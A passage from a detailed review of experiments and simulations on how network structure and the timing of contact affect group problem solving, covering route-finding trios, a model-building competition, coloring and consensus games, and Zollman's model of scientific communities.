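| Best route, compared with occasional contact | +33% | – | +8% |
| Mean route, compared with occasional contact | −9% | – | +42% |

When people worked alone, their best routes were good but their average route was poor. Constant contact improved the average but made the best routes worse. Groups with occasional contact did well on both measures. Akçakır and colleagues saw the same trade-off between best and average results when they simulated groups with constant contact and with none.

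The difference between 33.3 and 48.3 per cent is less secure than some of the others. It was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for the map, the number of maps people had already done, and their scores on a pretest. The p-value is then about 0.03, and correcting for three possible comparisons between treatments would raise it to about 0.09. The controls also made the difference larger. In the raw percentages, the odds of finding the shortest route under constant contact were 54 per cent of the odds under occasional contact, compared with 41 per cent in the regression. Controlling for strong predictors tends to have this effect in a logistic regression, even when the randomisation is sound, and the map was a very strong predictor, with the odds of success on the second map nine times those on the first.

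The 4-point difference between occasional contact and no contact was not significant. There is also no good evidence that people working alone found the shortest route more often than people in constant contact. In the regression, the gap between those two groups is about half the gap between constant and occasional contact.

The length of each group's best route gives firmer evidence against constant contact, because it also shows how close the unsuccessful groups came. Groups in constant contact had longer best routes than groups with occasional or no contact (p < 0.001 for both), and those two treatments did not differ significantly from each other.

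Groups with no contact did clearly worse on the mean route than groups in either of the other treatments (again p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Bernstein and colleagues detected no difference between constant and occasional contact, which does not establish their claim that the two were equally good. The estimate slightly favours constant contact, but the data are compatible with its mean being anywhere from about a quarter better to 12 per cent worse than that of occasional contact.

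Groups with more contact tried fewer different routes, and the differences among all three conditions were reliable. People working in isolation tried the most routes but did not find the shortest one more often than groups with occasional contact.

These tests treat each trial as one unit, except the mean-route test, which uses every route drawn. The researchers analysed 514 trials, including a second set described below. The average player took part in five of them, so the trials are not fully independent. For the shortest-route and best-route tests, the researchers allowed for this by treating trials with the same best performer as related, but this does not account for any overlap among the other two members.

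### What a leader can learn from worse routes

With occasional contact, group members' routes became more alike in rounds when they could see one another's work and less alike in rounds when they could not. With constant or no contact, routes mostly grew more alike. People in isolation were independently approaching similar good routes, while people in constant contact were also copying one another.

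The largest improvements in the experiment came in the contact rounds of the occasional treatment. Members with poor routes improved in those rounds because they could copy a better one. The leaders had no better route to copy, but they also improved more in those rounds than in rounds without contact.

Leaders could benefit from their partners' worse routes because those routes may include correct legs that the leader's route lacks. According to the researchers' fitted estimates, leaders typically had about 19 to 22 of the 25 legs right, and their partners' routes contained a few of the correct legs they were missing. Leaders saw more of these missing legs with occasional contact than with constant contact, where the other two routes were often near-copies of their own. Partners' routes contained the most missing legs when people worked alone, but then nobody could see anyone else's route.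 After a period apart, leaders in the occasional treatment also made their routes more like their partners' routes, which is consistent with borrowing parts of them.

The Harvard Gazette's *Problem-solving techniques take on new twist* (2018) reports that under constant contact, weaker members tended to copy stronger ones, who generally ignored them. With occasional contact, the weaker members' ideas helped the stronger ones.

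Lazer and Friedman's agents, that copy only whole solutions better than their own, could not learn this way. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) note that models of group search usually rely on simple rules such as copying the best solution. They list slow or intermittent contact among the ways to keep solutions diverse for longer, and argue that this diversity leads to better final solutions but delays consensus. Diversity had a further use in the route experiment, because people could combine parts of different solutions as well as choose between them.

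The evidence for this mechanism is less direct than the evidence that the treatments differed. The estimates come from a regression with automatically selected predictors, and the experiment did not assign which leaders saw useful legs. The definition of a leader may also exaggerate the improvement. A player counted as leading only if nobody in the group had a better route in the previous round or the current one. This excludes leaders who lost the lead in the current round, who are likely to have improved least.

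Shore also offers a social explanation in the Boston University interview. He suggests that it is hard to depart from a consensus "without feeling kind of silly", and that people experimented more when others were not watching. Embarrassment probably had little effect on anonymous strangers at computers. Shore expects breaks to matter more in face-to-face meetings, where people defer to friends and bosses, but the experiment did not include such meetings.

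### When the computer saved the best route

In the first set of trials, players saw their own route from the previous round but not their earlier ones. Anyone who tried a new route that turned out worse had to reconstruct the better one from memory. Bernstein and colleagues ran a second set in which the screen also showed each player's own best route so far. Players could load it with one click, then edit it or submit it unchanged.

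Saved routes improved the mean in all three treatments (p between 0.009 and 0.020) but reduced the number of different routes by 20 to 29 per cent. Occasional contact no longer gave groups an advantage in finding the shortest route, which they found in 39.1 per cent of trials with constant contact, 39.3 with occasional contact and 38.1 with none.

To see why, the researchers looked at near misses, meaning rounds in which a player had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right and nobody in the group had yet found the shortest route. (A player can't have exactly 24 right, because 24 correct legs determine the last one.) The final column is the product of the two before it.

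| Contact | Saved routes | Found the shortest route | Rounds that were near misses | Near misses followed by an improvement | Both, as a share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | 33.3% | 18.5% | 2.9% | 0.54% |
| Occasional | No | 48.3% | 10.6% | 8.9% | 0.94% |
| None | No | 44.1% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 0.57% |
| Constant | Yes | 39.1% | 21.6% | 2.2% | 0.48% |
| Occasional | Yes | 39.3% | 17.8% | 2.2% | 0.39% |
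| None | Yes | 38.1% | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.47% |

Without saved routes, players in constant contact were often close to the answer but rarely got closer. Players with occasional contact were close less often, but when they were, they were three times as likely to improve. Saving routes brought players with occasional contact close more often but cut their chance of improving to 2.2 per cent, the same as under constant contact. Groups with no contact and no saved routes found the shortest route more often than their 0.57 per cent in the final column would suggest.

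The second set of trials had the same periods without contact and five rounds of contact, so breaks alone are not enough to produce the benefit. The benefit seems to depend on what people do during the break. If they stay close to their own best route, they have little new to show one another when contact resumes. He and colleagues likewise interpret the 2018 result as a case in which breaks restored independent exploration.

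This is good evidence about the cause, with two reservations. The fall from 48.3 to 39.3 per cent in the occasional treatment is not significant in the researchers' regression (p of about 0.16), so chance may account for part of the change. Some of the advantage over constant contact in the length of the best route also remained, though it shrank from 33 per cent to about 11 per cent.

### One schedule for three people

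Whenever contact was on, each of the three people saw both of the others, so the group was a complete network. The experiment shows that a complete network can perform differently depending on when its links are active. It does not show whether a ring performs better than a small-world network, or whether a larger group should divide into cliques.

The experiment also didn't separate the timing of contact from its amount. Players in constant contact saw their partners' routes 16 times, and players with occasional contact saw them five times. Seeing the routes in five consecutive rounds, or seeing one partner's route in every round, might have worked as well as regular breaks. Bernstein and colleagues tested only one interval and leave open how the best interval depends on the difficulty of the problem or the structure of the network.

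Earlier research had already combined solo and group work. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Group Dynamics May Be Killing Innovation* describes an experiment in which students who worked alone before working together produced better ideas, on average, than students who worked as a team. The first group switched from solo to group work only once, so the experiment does not test repeated breaks.

The researchers expect no benefit from breaks on smooth problems, which need little exploration, or on problems so rugged that part of one good solution is worthless in another. Shore also expects none on simple coordination tasks, such as getting one person to the door at seven and another to the podium, where experimenting is unwanted. *Improving the Rhythm of Your Collaboration*, an article for managers by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review, makes a much broader claim in its subheading,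 that alternating between connection and solitary focus is "essential for problem-solving". An experiment with trios drawing routes cannot support that claim.

A fixed timetable may also be a crude way to get the benefit of occasional contact. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) simulated ten agents who combine elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones. One comparison group worked alone for three rounds and then all shared in the next, a schedule modelled on the 2018 experiment. This group discovered fewer elements than groups whose sharing rules took account of what each agent already had. One such rule sends rare discoveries to agents who lack them, and reports a failed combination only to agents who could otherwise repeat it.

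Colas and colleagues then kept the best rules' timing, senders and number of messages but randomized the contents, and the advantage disappeared. Their agents are programs with a fixed tendency to use the messages they receive, so people might respond differently.

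## A competition among data scientists (2020)

In the route experiment, whenever group members were in contact, everyone was linked to everyone else. Brackbill and Centola kept groups in contact throughout and varied who was linked to whom. They recruited 180 people with statistical training and had them build predictive models in groups. In each of eight paired comparisons, the group with fewer links finished ahead. No other experiment with human groups follows Lazer and Friedman's simulation so closely or agrees with it so fully. The results may agree partly because the software prevented participants from doing several things that people can do but the simulated agents cannot.

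### Choosing predictors

Each participant received a data set and a list of variables that might help to predict an outcome. In one data set, the outcome was a large company's weekly sales, and there were 14 candidate variables. A model could include or exclude each variable, so there were 2^14 = 16,384 possible models. A solution is therefore a string of yes-or-no choices, as in the simulation.

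The software scored each model by the Bayesian Information Criterion, a standard measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L measures how well the model fits the data, k is the number of quantities it estimates (one per predictor, plus an intercept), and n is the number of observations. A lower score is better. The sales data had 1,000 observations, so each extra predictor added a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9 points, and a predictor that added little new information made the score worse.

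To make the landscapes rugged, Brackbill and Centola mixed each variable with the next one in the list, so that their information overlapped. As a result, some variables helped only in combination with another. An invented example shows how this creates a local peak:

| Change to the model | Gain in fit | Penalty | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add price | 4 | 6.9 | −2.9 |
| Add advertising | 5 | 6.9 | −1.9 |
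| Add both | 22 | 13.8 | +8.2 |

Someone who adds one variable at a time finds that either addition makes the model worse, although adding both would improve it.

Each game had 15 one-minute rounds. In each round, participants could add or remove one variable, copy a neighbour's whole model, or keep their own. Plots on the screen showed which variables might help. If a change made the score worse, the software restored the earlier model. The option to copy appeared only when a neighbour had a better model, which a pop-up box pointed out. Participants earned up to $10, depending on the quality of their final model.

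The term "data scientists" somewhat overstates the participants' expertise. They had to understand linear regression, and those who answered a question about their training had taken an average of three college-level statistics courses. The standard deviation was 3.6, which suggests that a few people had a lot of training and many had little.

### Two networks, four visible solutions

In each trial, two groups worked at the same time on the same data, with the same starting models. One group was a complete network, and the other was a ring lattice, in which each person is linked to the two nearest people on each side. The groups had 10 members in seven trials and 20 in the other. The average path length was 1 in the complete networks, 1.67 in the lattices of 10 and 2.89 in the lattice of 20.

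Each person has nine neighbours in the complete network of ten and four in the lattice. To give everyone the same amount to read, Brackbill and Centola showed people in the complete network only the best four of their neighbours' solutions, a control that the number-guessing study lacked. The solutions shown still differed in quality, since the best four of nine will usually be better than those of four fixed neighbours. For someone who only wants to copy the best model in view, seeing the top four is as good as seeing all nine. The networks also differed in number of neighbours and clustering, so the result does not isolate the effect of path length.

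The lattice was not very slow, either, because nobody in a group of ten is more than three steps from anyone else. If starting scores are random, each person in the lattice has a one in five chance of outscoring all four of their neighbours, so on average two of the ten start with nothing better to copy, compared with one in the complete network. If everyone else copies, the group in the lattice begins by searching about two hills instead of one. The person leading on the lower hill has only one or two rounds before they see the higher solution.

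### The lead changes hands

After the first round, the average solution in the complete networks was 69 per cent better than in the lattices (p = 0.02). By the last round, the lattices had both a better average solution and a better best solution in all eight trials. Their best solutions were 20 per cent better on average. Groups in lattices found the best possible model in four trials, and groups in complete networks found it in none.

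These percentages compare rescaled scores, not the accuracy of the predictions. Brackbill and Centola rescaled the scores so that 0 is the group's average starting score and 1 is the best possible score. Suppose two groups each start at an average BIC of 1,300 and the best possible is 1,100. A group that reaches 1,150 scores 0.75, and one that reaches 1,120 scores 0.90. The second group counts as 20 per cent better, although its BIC is less than 3 per cent lower.

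By round 8, 58 per cent of people in the lattices had a better model than anyone in the paired complete network, and by the end 84 per cent did. Brackbill (2017), in *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation*, a dissertation that analyses seven of the eight trials, added up the groups' average scores round by round. Because the lattices had started behind, their running total did not pass that of the complete networks until after round 13. Total points over 15 rounds, the measure on which efficient networks did better in the oil search, would have differed little between the two networks.

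People in the two networks explored about equally often (p = 0.95), but those in the lattices together tried 36 per cent more distinct solutions (p = 0.02). Brackbill and Centola conclude that people in the lattices searched from more starting points rather than searching more. In the complete networks, 64 per cent of people copied the best available solution in the first round. If ten people hold the same model and each changes one of its 14 variables at random, they test only about seven different changes between them.

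The 36 per cent figure counts only solutions that somebody adopted. The software undid changes that made a model worse, so a group on a local peak added nothing to its count, however many changes its members tried. The figure therefore partly measures how long a group kept improving. Brackbill gives a more direct measure of diversity. On average, two members' models differed in 4.4 variables in the lattices and 2.8 in the complete networks.

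The dissertation also reports that, one round after someone discovered their group's eventual best solution, 76 per cent of people in the complete networks had adopted it, compared with 32 per cent in the lattices. In a lattice of ten, only four of the other nine people can see a new solution, so the number of links alone could explain much of this gap.

### Eight pairs, three data sets

The p-value for both final comparisons was 0.008, or 2/2^8, the smallest value possible with eight pairs. It would have been the same however narrowly the lattices had won each trial. Winning all eight pairs is strong evidence that the lattices had some advantage, but it is compatible with their winning as few as 63 per cent of such pairs in the long run.

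Brackbill and Centola write that each trial used a unique problem, but their supporting information lists only three data sets. The researchers shuffled the order of the variables between trials, which hid the pattern of correlations from participants but left the landscape unchanged.

| Data set | Trials | Possible models | Local peaks, including the best | Trials in which the lattice found the best model |
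|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine ratings | 1 | 2,048 | 11 | 0 |
| Popularity of online news | 2 | 16,384 | 9 | 0 |
| Sales forecast | 5 | 16,384 | 16 | 4 |

All four discoveries of the best model came from the sales data. Eight pairs is the right count for a claim about these three problems, but a claim about complex problems in general rests on only three examples, and a result of three out of three would occur by chance a quarter of the time. The oil-search data had the same limitation because the many games used only eight networks.

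The landscapes were only mildly rugged. The one for the sales data had 16 local peaks. If every change to a 14-variable model produced a random new score, about one model in 15 would be a local peak, or nearly 1,100 in all. Herrmann and colleagues found that the line beat the complete network only on problems of moderate difficulty, so the lattice's advantage here may not hold on much harder ones.

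### A faithful test or a forced one?

*The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) lists four conditions under which the theory applies. People repeatedly choose between looking for a new solution and copying one. They can copy only their direct contacts. They can see how good those contacts' solutions are, and they have no information about which solutions are popular or successful in the wider group. The competition was built to meet these conditions, without which it wouldn't test the theory.

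The participants also had enough freedom to prove the theory wrong. They chose which variables to try, using the plots and their own knowledge of what might affect sales or the taste of wine, whereas the simulated agents make random changes. The participants could refuse to copy, and if all of them had refused, the links would have made no difference.

Most people copied a neighbour's model in the first round, although they could have waited. Pay depended only on the final model, and a neighbour's better model would normally still be available later, or have been replaced by an even better one. In the complete network, a person could have worked alone for 14 rounds and copied the leader in the last. Lazer and Friedman assumed that people copy this readily, but players in the oil search were much less willing to do so.

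The software encouraged copying. Brackbill explains that the pop-up boxes and default settings were meant to make the best choice obvious, so that fewer people would fail to copy it and shrink the difference between the networks. Even so, about a quarter of people in the complete networks did not copy the best solution in the round after its discovery. No group played without the prompts, so the experiment cannot separate people's own eagerness to copy from the effect of the prompts.

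The rules on search are a more serious problem. If everyone in a group holds the same model and it is a local peak, the group's score cannot rise for the rest of the game. Nobody has a better model to copy, no single change improves the model, and the software undoes any change that makes it worse. In the invented example, a statistician who suspected that price and advertising work together could not have tested the idea. Students in the number-guessing study, by contrast, could leave a local peak by typing a distant number.

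Brackbill and Centola acknowledge that their design kept people on local peaks once they had found them, but argue that a longer game would have helped only the lattices, since the complete networks were already stuck. That is true if the software stayed the same, but people who could accept a worse model for a few rounds might have used the extra time to leave their local peaks.

The complete networks therefore stalled late largely because of the rules. What participants contributed was copying one another, which brought everyone to the same peak so early. The experiment is good evidence that fast copying harms a group whose members cannot go backwards, but only weak evidence that people free to go backwards would stay stuck.

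Brackbill and Centola defend the restriction as realistic for businesses under pressure to show continual improvement, fields whose established standards discourage exploration, and professions in which a risky new approach could bring a lawsuit. The rules are a reasonable model of those settings but fit research less well, since a researcher can often pursue an approach that performs worse at first. Centola nevertheless draws the broad lesson from this and related work that organisations and whole industries facing complex problems should arrange for only modest, intermittent exchange of information.

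The search was also artificial because participants tested one change a minute by hand. A working data scientist with 14 candidate variables could have a computer fit every combination, as the researchers did to identify the best possible model.

Akçakır and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it would be informative to limit participants explicitly to copying and see whether slower communication then does better. They do not cite the 2020 competition, which had already come close to doing this. Slower communication did better in that competition, which fits their own simulation, where sparse networks do better when agents can learn from one another only by copying.

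### Relaxing the rules

In one trial, Brackbill and Centola let people change as many variables as they liked before submitting a model. People changed more than one variable in 38 per cent of their attempts to explore. These larger changes improved the score 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 19.4 per cent for single changes. The group in the lattice network won this trial as well and found the best possible model.

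This trial addresses the objection directly, but it is only one pair, and either network would win a single pair half the time by chance. The success rates are also inconclusive. Single changes do better on average, but they never succeed from a local peak, which is where larger changes are most valuable. If larger changes succeeded anywhere near as often from a peak as elsewhere, a 9.8 per cent chance per attempt would give a stuck group of ten a reasonable chance of escaping within a few rounds.

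Brackbill treats this trial as a separate check on the main results, but describes it differently in the dissertation's two chapters. In one, both groups could make several changes at once. In the other, Brackbill compares a complete network that could do this with lattices that could not. The 20 extra participants fit the first account, since they would fill two groups of ten. Leaving the trial out raises the smallest possible p-value to 2/2^7, or 0.016, so the main finding does not depend on the trial.

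To test this more broadly, Brackbill and Centola simulated 100 agents for 50 rounds on landscapes with 14 yes-or-no choices, each of which interacted with five others. The agents normally followed Lazer and Friedman's rule, but with some probability they jumped to a random solution, whether it was better or worse. The complete network did best when 5 per cent of moves were jumps, but the sparse network still beat it. With more jumps both networks did worse, and the gap between them narrowed as the share of jumps rose to 50 per cent.

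The researchers conclude that their result is not very sensitive to the one-change rule. The simulation supports this only for random jumps, which differ greatly from what a thoughtful person would do. A jump can land on any of 16,384 solutions, most of them bad. A stuck statistician would be more likely to change two related variables together, or to keep a slightly worse model for a round and build on it. The simulation includes neither of these moves, both of which stay close to a solution that is already good.

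Brackbill separately simulated agents who sometimes ignore a better solution and explore instead. The lattice's advantage shrank as agents did this more often. The lattice still won most of the simulated trials with groups of ten when agents ignored better solutions 25 per cent of the time, which was about the rate among people in the complete networks.

In simulations of larger groups, with up to 1,000 agents and 15 rounds, the lattice still led on the best solution, but the complete network had the better average when agents ignored better solutions a quarter of the time. In a lattice of 1,000 agents with four neighbours each, the average path is about 125 steps long, so a discovery never reaches most of them in 15 rounds. The two measures may therefore agree only in small groups, as they did in the human trials.

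Brackbill and Centola suggest fewer meetings and smaller working groups for organisations that want to slow the spread of solutions. The experiment tested neither idea, because people were in contact in every round and only one trial used a different group size. The dissertation offers some support for changing when groups meet, again from simulation. Brackbill had 100 agents search alone until a meeting where they could all see each other's solutions. Groups that first met in round 10 ended with better average solutions than groups that first met in round 5, which did better than those that first met in round 1.

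## Coordination puzzles on networks

In a coordination problem, whether a choice is good depends on what others choose. For example, driving on the left is wise only if other drivers do the same. A group may therefore have all the ideas it needs and still fail because its members' choices do not fit together. In the data scientists' competition, by contrast, one person could in principle have found the best model alone, and everyone else could then have copied it.

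Lazer and Friedman's argument for sparse networks has little force in coordination puzzles, because there may be no better idea that slow communication could preserve. In some puzzles, a person must even avoid copying a successful neighbour. Most coordination experiments have found that extra links or information help, but there are exceptions.

### Five people and one common symbol

The early experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a coordination puzzle. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) describes five students seated around a table, separated by partitions. Each had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The students passed written notes through slots until everybody knew which symbol it was. Leavitt could create any network by blocking some of the slots.

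The task requires no insight. One person has to collect the information from all five cards, which takes at least four messages, and sending out the answer takes another four. For n people the minimum is 2(n − 1) messages, whatever the network.

Leavitt tested five groups in each of four networks: a star (the hub-and-spoke network of the murder mystery), a circle, a chain and a Y. Groups in the star sent few messages, organised themselves well and had a clear leader. Groups in the circle sent many messages, worked erratically and had no leader, but their members were more satisfied.

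According to Shore and colleagues, the early experiments showed that stars also beat complete networks. Leavitt's thesis did not test a complete network, but *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets* (Shaw and Rothschild, 1956) compared the two over several days. Groups in the complete network mostly had everyone send to everyone, while groups in the star sent messages through the centre. If five people each send their card to all the others, one note at a time, they write 20 messages instead of the eight needed in a star.

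In theory, a star is slower than a network with unrestricted links. Suppose that each person can write one note per unit of time. In a star, the person at the centre receives four notes in the first unit and needs four more units to send out the answer, five in total. Leavitt calculated that five people with unrestricted links could finish in three. But they would first have to work out who should write to whom and in what order, while a star leaves them little choice. In *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, Guetzkow and Simon (1955) therefore distinguished a network's effect on how a group organises itself from its effect on the task.

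Shore and colleagues explain the star's success similarly. They say that because people could use only one link at a time, extra links made them less sure that they were communicating efficiently. They consider this restriction unusual, since people in a meeting or on social media can address several others at once. They also cite a 1960 study by Mulder, in which centralised networks did better on both simple and difficult problems once the group had developed a centralised way of making decisions.

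### Choosing a different colour from the neighbours

Later experimenters let everyone see all their neighbours' choices continuously. In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006) assigned 38 students at a time to positions in a network, one per position. The group had five minutes to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched, from a menu with only as many colours as this required. Players could change colour at any time but could not talk, and success earned them $5.

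Four of the six networks began as a ring. One of these had 5 extra links between randomly chosen people, and another had 20. In the leader cycle, two people had 19 neighbours each and everyone else had three. The researchers built the last two networks by preferential attachment, in which each newcomer tends to link to people who already have many links, so a few members become highly connected.

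| Network | Colours needed | Mean number of neighbours | Average path length | Mean time, seconds | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 9.76 | 144 | 5 of 6 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 2.26 | 5.63 | 121 | 7 of 7 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.05 | 3.34 | 66 | 6 of 6 |
| Leader cycle | 2 | 3.84 | 2.31 | 41 | 7 of 7 |
| Preferential attachment, sparser | 3 | 3.84 | 2.63 | 220 | 2 of 6 |
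| Preferential attachment, denser | 4 | 5.68 | 2.08 | 155 | 4 of 6 |

The mean times count an unsolved game as 300 seconds. Among the four networks built on a ring, groups tended to solve games faster when the average path length was shorter (the correlation between path length and time was 0.45, p = 0.02).

A plain ring is slow to solve, as an example with eight people shows. Suppose they hold, in order, red, blue, red, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The fourth and fifth people clash, and so do the eighth and first. If the fifth person switches to red, they clash with the sixth instead. This moves the conflict one place along the ring, and it disappears only after the sixth, seventh and eighth people switch too. Until the last switch, nobody's move reduces the number of conflicts, and nobody can see which way the conflict should move. In a ring of 38, as many as 19 people may have to switch.

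Extra links make each person's task harder, because each person has more neighbours to differ from. But Kearns and colleagues argue that these links make the group's task easier by reducing the number of steps a conflict has to travel.

The researchers also ran a simple computer program on the same networks, and its order of difficulty for the ring-based ones was the reverse of the human order. The program repeatedly picked a random person with a conflict and gave them a colour that none of their neighbours had, or a random colour if no such colour was available. It needed 378 colour changes on the plain ring and 8,797 on the leader cycle, so a simulation built on this rule would have led a researcher to recommend the wrong network for people.

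However, the human results come from only 55 students in two sessions, so the 38 games are far from independent.

### Seeing the whole network

Groups solved 25 of the 26 games on ring-based networks but only 6 of the 12 on preferential-attachment networks. Kearns and colleagues conclude that preferential attachment makes colouring harder. Highly connected members cannot be the whole reason, because the leader cycle has two and groups solved it faster than any other network. The preferential-attachment networks also needed three or four colours instead of two, so the comparison does not separate the effect of network shape from that of the number of colours.

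Much of the difficulty seems to have come from what the players could see. In some games they saw only their neighbours' colours, in others they also saw how many links each neighbour had, and in a minority they saw the colours of the entire network. More information shortened the games on ring-based networks but lengthened them on preferential-attachment networks, where all four games that showed the entire network failed.

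Those four failures strongly affect the averages. Without them, groups solved the denser preferential-attachment network every time, in a mean of 82 seconds, compared with 144 for the plain ring. Groups still failed to solve the sparser one in two of four games. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that seeing the whole of such a network confuses people than that the network itself does.

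A ring-based network has only two solutions, and swapping the colours turns one into the other. Players who saw the whole ring could tell which solution the group was closer to and move towards it together. Groups whose players had only a local view often swung back and forth between the two. The preferential-attachment networks had no such obvious target. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the full view of these networks overloaded players or distracted them from their own neighbourhoods, but four games are too few to tell which.

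Players without a conflict also switched to a colour that created one, which happened 181 times across the 38 games. Many players said afterwards that they had done this on purpose to get the group out of a deadlock. The software in the data scientists' competition would have undone such a move.

### Links that inform and links that constrain

Long-range links do not always make colouring easier. Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, had 36 students play the colouring game and a consensus game on the same 18 networks. In the consensus game, everybody had to settle on the same one of nine colours. The starting network was a chain of six cliques of six people, with only one member of each clique linked to the neighbouring cliques. The researchers then moved some or all of the links inside the cliques to random places,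 keeping the total number of links the same.

Groups solved all 18 colouring games and 17 of the 18 consensus games. Random links made consensus faster and colouring slower (p < 0.02 for each). In the consensus games on clustered networks, each clique quickly agreed on a colour and then spent most of the game in a standoff with the others. Colouring suits cliques better, presumably because a clique can settle its colours with little regard to the rest of the network. The rewiring probably also changed how many colours the players had, because the researchers always supplied the minimum. A network without cliques may need fewer than the six colours that a clique of six requires.

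Simulated players who chose the colour that caused the fewest immediate conflicts reproduced the opposite trends seen in the two games. This rule differs only slightly from the one that produced the wrong order in 2006, although the networks also differed.

An extra link in the colouring game lets two players see each other's colours, but it also requires them to choose different ones. Suppose six players, A to F, sit in a ring in that order and have two colours to choose from. A and D, who sit opposite each other, have different colours in every solution, so linking them rules nothing out. But A and C, two seats apart, have the same colour in every solution, so linking them makes the puzzle impossible. With three colours the puzzle stays solvable, but linking A and C reduces the number of solutions from 66 to 30.

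A conference paper by Daniel Enemark and others, *Does more connectivity help groups to solve social problems* (2011), distinguishes between redundant and constraining links. In its experiments, both kinds increased communication, but redundant links helped groups coordinate while constraining links hindered them.

The best-known evidence for adding links comes from puzzles in which every link was redundant. In *Connected Coordination*, McCubbins, Paturi and Weller (2009) ran 104 colouring games with groups of 16 on five networks that needed only two colours. Everyone earned $1 if the group succeeded within three minutes. In most games, each player also had a favourite colour and earned a bonus of $1 to $4 for ending on it.

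Without bonuses, groups solved 18 of 19 games, in 31 seconds on average, whatever the network. With bonuses they solved 36 of 85, and with the largest bonus only 6 of 24. Bonuses gave neighbours who both wanted red a reason to wait for the other to choose a different colour. Rising bonuses reduced performance the most in the two networks with the fewest links, a plain ring and a pair of rings joined by a single link.

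The number of links does not fully explain performance, though. A ring with six extra links maintained its performance about as well as the best-connected network when the bonus rose, while performance fell on a network with slightly more links. The results come from only four groups of people, each of which played about 30 games.

### Why neighbours' neighbours matter

Suppose neighbours A and B are both blue in a two-colour game. One of them has to change, but if both do, they will clash again as reds. A can decide better by looking at B's other neighbours. If they are red, B cannot change without causing new conflicts, so A should. If they are blue, B has good reason to change and A can wait.

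Enemark, McCubbins and Weller (2014), in *Knowledge and networks*, tested how seeing more of the network affected groups of 16 players in 161 colouring games. Among the four views compared, solving time fell most when players could see their neighbours' neighbours as well as their neighbours. Seeing the entire network helped mainly when it had few links. Players who saw only their neighbours took about 71 seconds longer on a plain ring than on the best-connected network, but this gap disappeared when players could see the entire network.

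Unlike in the 2006 experiment, the full view did not significantly slow groups on any network, perhaps because these networks were smaller and needed only two colours. Enemark and colleagues suggest showing people more of a network as an alternative to adding links, because seeing more adds no constraints. McCubbins and Weller (2020), in *Coordination, Communication, and Information*, add that highly connected people can help a group coordinate, but only if others know enough about the network to identify them.

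Some parts of academic work resemble colouring problems. Kearns and colleagues give the example of lecturers sharing a limited number of rooms, where events that overlap in time need different rooms. They also mention people in an organisation who each develop an expertise that nobody nearby has. Shore and colleagues apply the idea to avoiding duplicate searches for facts, as in their attack game. They acknowledge that the colouring studies mostly varied the number of links rather than clustering, so extending those results to clustering is an inference.

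### Agreeing on the right colour

Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, studied groups that had to agree on one particular colour without being told which, whereas in the colouring games any valid arrangement would do. At the start of each round, the computer chose red or blue. It gave 60 per cent of the players a private hint of the right colour and the other 40 per cent a private hint of the wrong one. Players then chose a colour, saw their neighbours' choices as they happened, and could switch as often as they liked. The round stopped as soon as everyone held the right colour, and each player earned 50 cents. If this didn't happen within the time limit of 60 to 90 seconds, nobody earned anything.

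The researchers let each player see only a few neighbours. They varied the number of neighbours and whether the wrong hints were spread evenly or concentrated in one or two neighbourhoods. The task would have been easy if players could see everyone, because they could have started with their own hints and then joined the majority. The researchers ran 34 groups of high-school students and 18 of university students, and each group played 16 rounds.

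| Group size | High-school students, rounds solved | University students, rounds solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 15 | 21% | 70% |
| 20 | not tested | 45% in the easiest condition, 5% in the hardest |

Brocas and Carrillo conclude that groups do worse when people have fewer neighbours and when wrong hints are concentrated. In their regressions, however, having fewer neighbours significantly reduced success only among the high-school students, and concentrated wrong hints did so only among the university students. Only five groups had 20 members, so the figures for that size are rough.

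Local agreement can hide disagreement in the wider group. In one of the researchers' examples, ten people in a group of 20 hold red and ten hold blue, arranged in two blocks. Only the four people at the borders have a neighbour who disagrees with them. The other 16 see complete agreement around them and can tell that the group still disagrees only because the clock is still running.

The two populations seem to have responded differently to that sign. University students switched more often, and they nearly always changed colour when everyone in their group of ten had settled on the wrong one. High-school students stayed on the wrong colour until time ran out in 8 per cent of rounds, compared with 1 per cent for university students. Brocas and Carrillo suggest that the high-school students assumed the mistake was in another neighbourhood.

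The stopping rule made the game easier than most tasks that involve pooling uncertain information. A group could succeed by agreeing on one colour, noticing that the round had not ended, and switching to the other. In 32 per cent of the rounds that university students played in groups of ten, all the players held the wrong colour at some point and then changed. Groups outside the laboratory rarely get such a clear signal that they are wrong, so these success rates probably overstate how well people would find the right answer from their hints and one another's choices alone.

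## Learning which option is better from neighbours' evidence

A group in the last coordination game could tell that it had settled on the wrong colour because the clock kept running. Doctors comparing two treatments have only their patients' results, which vary by chance, and they learn about a treatment only while somebody is using it. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated scientists in this position and found that groups whose members saw fewer of their colleagues' results were more likely to settle on the better treatment, though they took longer.

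Scientists in Zollman's model share evidence and draw their own conclusions from it, unlike Lazer and Friedman's agents, who copy solutions and always know how good a solution is. Sharing evidence can still do harm, because scientists who see the same misleading results will abandon a good treatment at the same time.

### An unlucky first round

Zollman begins with four medical researchers who can use an old treatment or a new one. They already know how often the old one works, so using it again teaches them nothing about which is better. Each researcher's belief is the probability they assign to the new treatment being better, and they use the new treatment if that belief is above 0.5.

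| Researcher | Belief at the start | Treatment used | Belief after seeing both new results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |
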